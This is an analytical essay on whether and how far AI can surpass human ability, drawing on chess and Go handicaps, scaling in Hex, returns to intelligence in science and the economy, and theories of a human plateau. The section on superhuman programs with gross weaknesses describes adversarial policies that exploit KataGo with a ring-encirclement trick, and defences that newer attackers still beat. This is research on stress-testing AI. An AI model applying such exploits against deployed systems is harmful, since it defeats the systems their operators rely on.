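Draws are the main difficulty. Suppose a perfect player never loses to Stockfish, and Stockfish draws 90% of their games. The perfect player then scores 55%, which puts it only 35 Elo points ahead. If Stockfish drew half the games, the lead would be 191 points. An engine that always drew would have the same rating as the perfect player, even if it often came close to losing.

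Top engines already draw most of their games against each other. In 3,000 games that Schröder reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 beat Leela Chess Zero 422 times, lost 382 times and drew 2,196 times, a lead of about five rating points. White won 731 of the 804 games that weren't drawn, so playing White mattered far more than the choice of engine. In correspondence chess, where players can consult engines, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) found that draws become more likely as ratings rise, until they are almost inevitable at the top. These results are good evidence, though not proof, that chess is a draw with perfect play.

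Draws can make one chess program's lead over another look small. Stockfish's developers report that version 19, the latest release, gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18, equivalent to a score of 56%. They also report that it wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses, where a pair is normally two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. If tied pairs were left out, a three-to-one ratio of wins to losses would correspond to a lead of 191 points.

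### Starting a game without a piece

A handicap avoids this problem because draws don't limit how large it can get. If the engine starts without a piece, its opponent has a winning advantage, and testers can increase the handicap until the two sides are level.

In 2020 grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. He lost the first and won the other five. Engines have since become much better at playing with a handicap. One is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero. The Spectator Australia describes a version tuned to play without a knight. Other versions play without a rook or a queen.

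| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | Lost a close match |
| Rook | Classical | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

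Nakamura is one of the world's best blitz players, but the extra rook helped him much less than expected, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead. Several grandmasters tried, but only Xiong succeeded, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

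People do much better when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, had an extra knight in 14 games against Leela and won one, drew seven and lost six. All six losses came in the ten games played with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Benjamin won his classical match, but *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Leela scored evenly when it started without its king's knight and struggled without its queen's knight.

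The rook games at classical speed took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the blitz rook games and 2321 in the classical ones, so longer thinking time gave its opponents an advantage of about 600 points. Part of a machine's lead over people in fast chess therefore comes from its speed. Everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

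From these games, Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, estimates that at classical speed a player given an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 to be level with Leela, and a player given an extra knight needs about 2600. On those figures, Carlsen should win comfortably with an extra knight if he has enough time. In blitz, the best players seem to need a handicap of more than a rook to break even.

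These results are a lower bound on how far play can exceed the human level, because a stronger engine might overcome a larger handicap. They also measure something slightly different from closeness to perfect play. Without a rook, Leela almost certainly starts in a lost position. If so, every move loses against a perfect opponent, and the theory of perfect play gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Leela wins because it chooses complicated positions in which people make mistakes.

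### Handicaps in Go

In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds to about one stone. Long before computers played well, professionals said they would need about three stones to play against God.

In January 2018 Tencent's Go program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and beat him. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played two games against the Korean program HanDol with a two-stone handicap and won one of them. Top professionals seem to be about level with the best programs when given two or three stones, although no long formal match has established the figure.

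Machines are either slightly or vastly better than people at Go, depending on the scale used. A lead of two or three handicap stones seems small when amateur ranks span more than 30, but the best programs win nearly every game against professionals when neither side has a handicap.

### How strength grows with computation

Researchers can measure a machine's skill all the way up to perfect play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of those sizes, so Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero and measured how far below it each network was.

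At first, extra training hardly helped, and the networks played about as badly as if they moved at random. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation until the networks played perfectly. During this rise, a network with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player made random attempts and the best attempt won, since a player with twice as many attempts would have the best one two-thirds of the time.

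Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Jones says this also widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points, but the fitted curve gives only about 270. Training a program to play perfectly on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the sevenfold trend continued, an 11×11 board would take six days and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years on the same card.

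Computation during a game can replace some of the computation used in training. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a network reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

Later work found a similar pattern in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers grows as a power of training computation, at least over part of the range, so each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed number of Elo points. The paper also shows that a game's branching makes a few positions very common and most very rare. That may help explain why further progress takes increasingly more computation, since a program that has mastered the common positions has to learn ones that rarely come up.

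### Superhuman programs with gross weaknesses

A program that plays well on average can still do badly against some opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them.

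In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A human beginner who can count a group's escape routes might see the threat. The same attack works against other strong programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

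An amateur beats the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because the Elo system is based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C.

The weakness has been hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring trick.

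Perfect play could not have such a weakness, because it guarantees its result against every opponent. KataGo plays far better than humans on average, but in its worst case it plays worse than a competent amateur. A program's lead over humans in ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

### A ceiling set by measurement error

Outside games, few tasks have a known top score. Predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence comes close. In CASP, a contest that biologists have run every two years since 1994, teams make predictions before the experimental results are public. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 80%, 92%, 98% and 100%,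 the score is 92.5.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. The organisers consider about 90 comparable to experimental accuracy, because experimental errors lead two laboratories to get slightly different structures for the same protein. Even a perfect predictor would therefore score below 100, and near the top of the scale nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the prediction or the experiment.

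This is an upper limit on what the test can measure, and there was still plenty to improve. A protein may change shape or join with several others, and a single correct structure doesn't show how the protein will respond to a drug.

### Depth and open-ended tasks

How far a machine can surpass humans at a task depends largely on the task's depth, meaning how many distinct levels of skill it allows. Chess skill can be divided into steps of 200 rating points, with the stronger player expected to score about 75% against an opponent one step below. *Giraffe* puts a beginner at about 1000, which makes Carlsen nine steps better than a beginner and Stockfish roughly five steps better than Carlsen. Tic-tac-toe has hardly any steps. Sotala points out that the limit need not be close to the human level. This is true of chess, but in checkers the best human players had almost reached the limit.

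Most work that people care about is more open-ended than any of these games. Software development and scientific research have no complete list of allowed moves and no set of final positions to work back from, so nobody can calculate the best possible result. We can't simply apply the measured gap between humans and machines in chess or Go to such work, because we don't know how much room there is for greater skill.

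Handicaps can still be useful there because they don't require knowing what perfect performance is. Researchers could give a human team ten times the machine's time or budget and see which produces the better program. The advantage people need to match the machine would measure its lead, but not how much further a better machine could go.

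## Returns to intelligence in science and strategy

Returns to intelligence are how much more a person or machine achieves in the world when the reasoning applied to a task improves. A better chess move helps as soon as someone plays it, but a better idea for a drug helps nobody until someone has made the drug and tested it on patients. Returns can be low even where reasoning could improve enormously, and a machine far above the human level would then make little difference.

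### Amodei's five limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could similarly hold back a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
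- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

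Amodei treats only physical law as an absolute limit. He expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks intelligence will get around many of them later.

### Projects that wait for experiments

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for reasoning and 40 for experiments that nobody can shorten. By Amdahl's law, even perfect, instantaneous reasoning would make the project at most 2.5 times faster.

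Amodei replies that better reasoning also yields better experiments. If the 40 days consist of ten four-day experiments, a reasoner that could learn as much from two well-chosen ones would finish in eight days, 12.5 times as fast as the original project. It might also invent a method that replaces animal experiments with quicker ones on cells. Better drugs shorten trials too, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients.

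Amodei, a former biologist, estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He notes that a few researchers make many of the discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it for gene editing.

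This is suggestive, but researchers who succeed once get more funding and better students, which helps them succeed again. And CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight partly because few people remember the hundreds of other odd findings about bacteria that led to nothing useful.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, even though the average pace would be at least as high in the first case. He doubts the second because some experiments have to be done one after another, and a year is too short for enough rounds, however many laboratories work in parallel.

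He also expects AI to keep getting smarter, but each gain to affect the world less as other factors become the main limits. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that a way around them exists or would be quick.

### A formal limit on the advantage of intelligence

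Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put a number on how much intelligence speeds up discovery. In the model, an agent has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. Only a share r of them are productive. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test pays off is therefore

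β + (1 − β)r.

Compare an agent whose β is 0.9 with one whose β is 0.1:

| Productive share of the pool | Success per test, β = 0.1 | Success per test, β = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 90.5% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |

As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches 9 but never exceeds it. Luuk then simulated agents that had to confirm some hypotheses before they could test others, and measured how long they took to exhaust the available gains. The more intelligent agent was 1.8 times faster when most of the knowledge was already in place and no useless hypotheses had been added to the pool. It was 8.9 times faster in a simulated physical science with nine added useless hypotheses for every real one. It was 82 times faster than an agent with a β of 0.0009.

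In a digital setting, forcing the agents to wait for authorisation at ten important steps cut the more intelligent agent's lead from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent wasted little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting made up a much larger share of its total time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit comes mostly from how Luuk defines intelligence. An agent with a β of 0.1 already picks the best hypothesis at least one time in ten, so no rival can do so more than ten times as often. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so the model can't show how far intelligence could exceed the human level. If β is 0.1 in some field, always picking the best hypothesis would make scientists at most ten times faster, and if it is 0.001, up to a thousand times faster.

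Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption, and admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The model also assumes that each test gives a yes-or-no answer about a single hypothesis. Luuk argues that richer tests would add little, but choosing tests well can matter a great deal even when every answer is yes or no, as in the earlier example of finding the load that breaks a part.

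All of Luuk's agents also end up at about the same level, because the pool of possible discoveries is fixed. The model compares how fast agents reach that level, but can't represent an agent that thinks of a hypothesis the others would never consider.

One result depends less on the definition of β. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical science setting and 9.4 in the digital one, mainly because each physical test took a hundred times as long. If tests are slow and must run in sequence, better choices can't reduce the total time below a certain minimum.

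### Weak links

Economists have a broader version of the bottleneck argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a large set of essential tasks, where the task in shortest supply is the weak link that limits output. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free food still can't serve more guests than its waiters can handle.

How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like one bun per burger. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. For σ below 1, GDP is then multiplied by

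(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating work that accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by about 18%. The gain would be 50% with σ at 0.5 and 238% with σ at 0.75.

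The assumption that nothing else changes is strong, because it means everyone whose work AI took over stays idle. If those people moved to the remaining tasks and raised output there by a quarter, the total gain at a σ of 0.3 would be nearly 50% instead of 18%, but still finite. Even if AI became infinitely productive at 95% of the economy, GDP would rise to only about 3.6 times its present level if output from the other 5% stayed the same.

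Growth changes as AI automates more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950. That figure is uncertain, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated. In their model, automation produces ideas, which lead to further automation. If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has automated the last tasks that hold back output.

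The model breaks down at that date, since infinite income is impossible, but it is useful for showing how slowly growth accelerates before then. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts much faster automation, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest case. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that growth can explode even when tasks are strong complements, if data from automated tasks help to automate others. How fast growth could become therefore depends both on the weak links and on how quickly machines take them over.

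The same reasoning applies to research, where steps that are hard to improve can hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence could remove this bottleneck by making those decisions too, but slow experiments could still hold research back.

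### What happened when code became cheap

Software development is a real test of weak links, because AI has made one step, writing code, much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared users of AI tools with similar developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Measure | Increase with all three generations of tools |
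|---|---|
| Coding activity (commits, or saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Autocomplete alone raised activity by 40%, and adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinite productivity on half the work would raise output by only 26%.

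Slow human steps may not explain the whole shortfall. People have only so much time to use apps, so a lack of demand could also explain why use didn't rise. And saved changes measure useful work poorly if an agent saves its work more often than a person does. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. It estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' output of code by 3.6%.

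A company can also remove a weak link by changing how it works. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a firm that aimed to double its code output with AI. At first, every extra change needed a reviewer. After the firm set this goal, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Later the firm let AI approve many changes automatically.

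People did not review faster, and changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, although the firm accepted them as often as other changes. The firm kept up by letting some changes skip human review, so this step was partly optional. Skipping it raises output only if the AI reviewers catch the problems that people would have caught.

These studies measure the effect of having more code available, which isn't the same as the effect of better reasoning. A system that could identify which program people needed might release less code, and people might use it far more.

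### Mathematics and laboratory science

In mathematics, a reasoner can do nearly all the work without waiting for results from the outside world. The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by AI systems required no experiments, and human review has been the slowest step.

Laboratory science still depends on slow experiments, even when AI does some of the work. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a lung disease and design a drug for it, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. It published trial results about four years later, in 2025. The trial had 71 patients and only 12 weeks of treatment, so the company still needs larger and longer trials.

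Better reasoning can produce results quickly when the necessary data already exist; otherwise, someone has to collect them first. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure in minutes, while measuring one can take months, but DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but, as Luuk notes, nobody detected it until 2012, because confirming the prediction required an enormous machine.

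The contrast supports Amodei's view that returns to intelligence vary by field, but it doesn't show how high they are in any one field. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing a technology such as molecular nanotechnology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it.

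If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. Studies of what expert-level AIs could build can therefore give a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, without describing one. Epoch AI found only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and calculated that it could double in size within weeks. That result suggests physical growth could be fast once the robots exist, but it doesn't show how long it would take to get them.

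### Long-range strategy

Businesses, armies and governments can't test most of their decisions with repeated experiments. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps little with long-range planning. The world is partly chaotic, and the further ahead a plan reaches, the more it depends on events nobody can predict. A very capable planner would therefore have a large advantage over short periods but a much smaller one over decades.

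They conclude that an AI pursuing long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who used AI tools for short tasks, such as writing code or analysing data. The people would set the strategy, and the tools would provide most of the skills at which machines are far better than humans.

In a study of Swedish men, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability, which is well above average but hardly exceptional. If strategy rewarded intelligence very strongly, one might expect company boards to look for much more of it, so the finding is some evidence that strategy does not. But boards also want leadership, experience and connections, and may not be good at choosing. The study also did not measure how much better a more intelligent person would do the job.

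The argument is strongest for plans that must be set in advance. But a strategist can usually revise a plan after each surprise, so long-range success can come from many good short-range decisions whose small advantages add up. For example, if two investors start with the same sum and one breaks even while the other earns 5% a year, the second will have 4.3 times as much as the first after 30 years, without needing a 30-year forecast.

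This weakens Barak and Edelman's premise more than their conclusion, because people with equally good tools could make good short-range decisions too. But if those people can't understand and act on the tools' advice quickly enough, an AI that decides for itself gains an advantage even if it predicts no further ahead than they do.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses evolution as evidence that returns to intelligence don't fall steeply around the human level. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection favours a larger or better brain only if the benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh demands like this. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Yudkowsky argues that this growth should have slowed sharply or stopped early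 on if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the one before.

He adds that the results were out of proportion to the change. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, but humans have travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees could not do so even if they had four times as long to think.

This is good evidence against a plateau between chimpanzees and humans, but weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level. Natural selection rewards reproductive success, which can depend on outwitting other members of the same species. Each generation may then need better brains to keep up, even if the improvement adds little to its ability to deal with nature.

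The Moon landing also depended heavily on accumulated knowledge. People 50,000 years ago had brains as large as ours but did not build rockets. Luuk makes the same point about Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the necessary measurements. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that chimpanzees have accumulated very little knowledge in all that time, so the ability to accumulate it is itself a benefit of better brains. That is probably right, but a large gain from crossing a threshold, such as acquiring language, doesn't imply that further improvements will help as much.

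### Achievement within the top 1%

If intelligence stopped mattering somewhere within the human range, people above that point should all achieve about the same amount. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, provides a test. It gave gifted children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance exam usually taken at about 17. The exam was hard enough to separate children who would all score near the maximum on an ordinary school test.

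In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people in the top 1% of ability, whom researchers had tracked for more than 25 years. The higher their mathematics score by age 13, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This held even among people with the same level of degree, so better qualifications can't fully explain it. Higher scorers in the study were also more likely to have doctorates and high incomes.

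The top 1% covers a wide range. On a standard IQ scale it begins at about 135, while the top one in 10,000 begins at about 156. That 21-point gap is as large as the one between an average person and someone who just makes the top 8%.

These findings are strong evidence against a plateau at the lower edge of the top 1%. They don't show that intelligence caused the whole difference, because children who score very high may also be more interested in science or get more encouragement. Some of the rewards are also competitive. A university has a limited number of posts, so a small advantage can win someone a post even if it adds little to what science achieves. Patents and publications are less limited in number, but counting who has at least one doesn't measure how valuable the work is.

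## Whether the human range lies near a plateau

Among people in the top 1% of mathematical ability, achievement kept rising with test scores. But no study of people alone can rule out that achievement levels off just above the best humans, so the evidence has to come from sources such as human evolution, brain biology and the progress of AI as it reaches the human level.

### The least intelligence that can build a civilisation

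In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Evolution usually takes hundreds of thousands of years to change a brain much, but people went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000. If a species builds a civilisation as soon as it is intelligent enough, it will have only just crossed that threshold. It would be a strange coincidence if the threshold lay right next to the upper limit on intelligence.

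The weak point is the phrase "as soon as it can". Our species is about 300,000 years old and spent most of that time without farms or cities. A cold and unstable climate may have made farming impractical until the last ice age ended. People in several parts of the world then took it up independently. If climate caused the delay, people may have been clever enough long before then, and their intelligence could have evolved past the minimum over thousands of generations.

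Being at the minimum also wouldn't show how much room there is above it. A child who has just learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly has the minimum skill needed for perfect play, and no one can play better. Bostrom's argument undermines the assumption that humans are a natural end point, but it doesn't show how far the actual limit is from the human level.

### Limits that apply to neurons

A stronger argument for room above humans is that the brain evolved under limits that don't apply to machines. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes several of these limits. For example, larger brains need longer connections, which slow signals down. Widening axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, speeds the signals up, but doubling the width adds only about 40% to the speed and doubles the energy use.

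Smaller neurons would shorten the connections, but axons can't shrink much further without misfiring. A neuron fires when tiny valves called ion channels open, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. In a thick axon, one open channel has too little effect to start a signal. In an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false one. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

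Simon Laughlin, the Cambridge neuroscientist behind these calculations, concludes that parts of the cortex work close to a physical limit. He expects further investment in brains to bring diminishing returns rather than a hard stop. The biologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. That these separate lineages arrived at the same design may mean there is little left to improve.

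This is good evidence that brains made of neurons are near a plateau, but it applies only to biology. Computer chips also become unreliable as their parts shrink, but engineers can start again with a different technology, while evolution can only modify existing parts. Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow with better hardware, including a much larger working memory and the ability to copy everything a system has learned. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AIs are counted.

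Escaping a limit helps only if that limit was holding intelligence back. Brain size alone clearly wasn't, since a cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's and the cow is no cleverer. Communication within the brain is a more likely limit. A 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. The study shows only a correlation, but it fits the idea that human thought is restricted by wiring that is slow and uses a lot of resources.

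### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching, and a mouse and a chimpanzee well to their left. People tend to picture the village idiot near one end of the line and Einstein near the other. All human brains share nearly the same design, so on Yudkowsky's view the difference between two people is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a chimpanzee. A machine that reached the lower end of the human range would then soon pass the upper end.

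AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that the range is wide. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Machines also took a long time to cross the range in games:

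| Game | Part of the human range | Time machines took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1300 to world champion | about 40 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | about 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range | about 25 years |
| Jeopardy! | Lower champion to above world champion | 2–3 years |

These figures count against Yudkowsky's picture, at least for board games. In chess, the human range is about twice as wide as Stockfish's lead over the best player, too wide to be a single point on the line. But much of that range comes from practice. A beginner may be as intelligent as a master who has studied the game for 20 years, so the ratings are weaker evidence of differences between brains.

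Similar brains can also perform very differently because of harmful mutations, which arise anew in every generation. AI Impacts points out that removing a random part from a machine often makes it worse without showing how to make it better. The variation among people is therefore little evidence of how much work it takes to improve on the best of them.

Neither picture shows where intelligence would plateau. AI Impacts compares the human range only with the space below it and does not address how far intelligence extends above it. Yudkowsky assumes that his line continues past Einstein. If he is right that the human range is narrow, machines will pass through it quickly, but they could still plateau just above it.

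### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no higher kind of mind exists, because people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares this to universality in computers. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but a machine that can run any program can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If people are universal in a similar way, machines can exceed them only in speed and memory, and people can improve both with notebooks and computers.

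Mathematicians can define computation precisely and prove that a machine is universal. Nobody has done the same for explanation, so the claim about people rests on an analogy and on their record of explaining things that once seemed mysterious.

Even if universality is true, it concerns only what a mind can do eventually. A person with a pencil can carry out every step that an AI chip can, but at one multiplication every ten seconds, they would need about 300 million years to repeat what an H100 chip does in one second. The two are equal in Deutsch's sense, but a rival with the chip would win any contest that ended within a human lifetime.

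Minds can also differ in how they search for explanations. One may find an idea on its tenth attempt and another on its billionth, even if both can understand it. Deutsch could reply that a good search method is a kind of knowledge, which people can learn, but this applies only to methods that a human brain can hold. A Go program uses millions of numbers to evaluate a position, and no player can learn to evaluate positions the same way by reading them.

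The argument also gives no good reason to expect only small differences in intelligence. If every healthy adult is a universal explainer, then so were Einstein and the average clerk at his patent office. Universality therefore allows gaps at least as large as the one between them, and it does not rule out an equally large gap above Einstein.

Some people who accept universality conclude that a person with good tools is nearer to an optimal mind than to a bee. This is hard to assess without a scale for such distances, but it looks doubtful if we compare raw computation. A honeybee has about a million neurons, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as a person. A one-gigawatt data centre could match the computation of more than a million human brains, based on Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. On this scale, a person is no nearer to the data centre than to the bee, and the data centre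 is itself far from optimal.

Giving the person the data centre as a tool would close the gap, but the tool might then be doing most of the thinking. Genewein and colleagues note that people could even match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To avoid this, they compare machines with tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years using 2010 technology.

### The abstraction barrier

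Deutsch argues for a ceiling on the kind of understanding a mind can have, while Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind proposes a barrier that would apply only to machines. Current AI systems learn mostly from human-made text and images, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner hypothesizes that such systems can recombine these concepts but can't form new basic ones, because forming them requires an agent that experiences the physical world and connects it with symbols.

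Genewein, Lerchner and colleagues illustrate this "abstraction barrier" with a thought experiment in which a modern AI model is trained on the usual amount of text, but the only science in it predates Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could derive general relativity or quantum mechanics without concepts such as calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person could have done it without those concepts either, just as Archimedes could not have discovered relativity. A fair test would give many copies of the model what scientists had over the next two centuries and more, including each other's results and the ability to run experiments.

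Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, makes a more specific argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He thinks a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with those assumptions. There was too little data at the time to find them by induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting points.

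*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses the earlier case of Max Planck. In 1900, classical physics could not account for the radiation given off by hot objects, and Planck solved the problem by assuming that energy comes in separate amounts proportional to frequency. Nothing in classical mechanics suggested this assumption. A system that always prefers small repairs to an existing theory would have kept modifying classical physics.

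These examples show that some discoveries need a new starting point. Whether language models can supply one is an empirical question. To overcome this barrier, Zahavy proposes building AI around a simulated physical world that it can act in. If that worked, the barrier would limit one way of building AI rather than machines in general.

Other claims are broader than their arguments support. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) presents formal bounds on language models as scientific tools, and holds that a model's knowledge is "strictly confined" to a boundary set by its training data. In one sense everyone is limited by the data they have, but a physicist who runs no new experiments can still work out consequences of old data that nobody had noticed.

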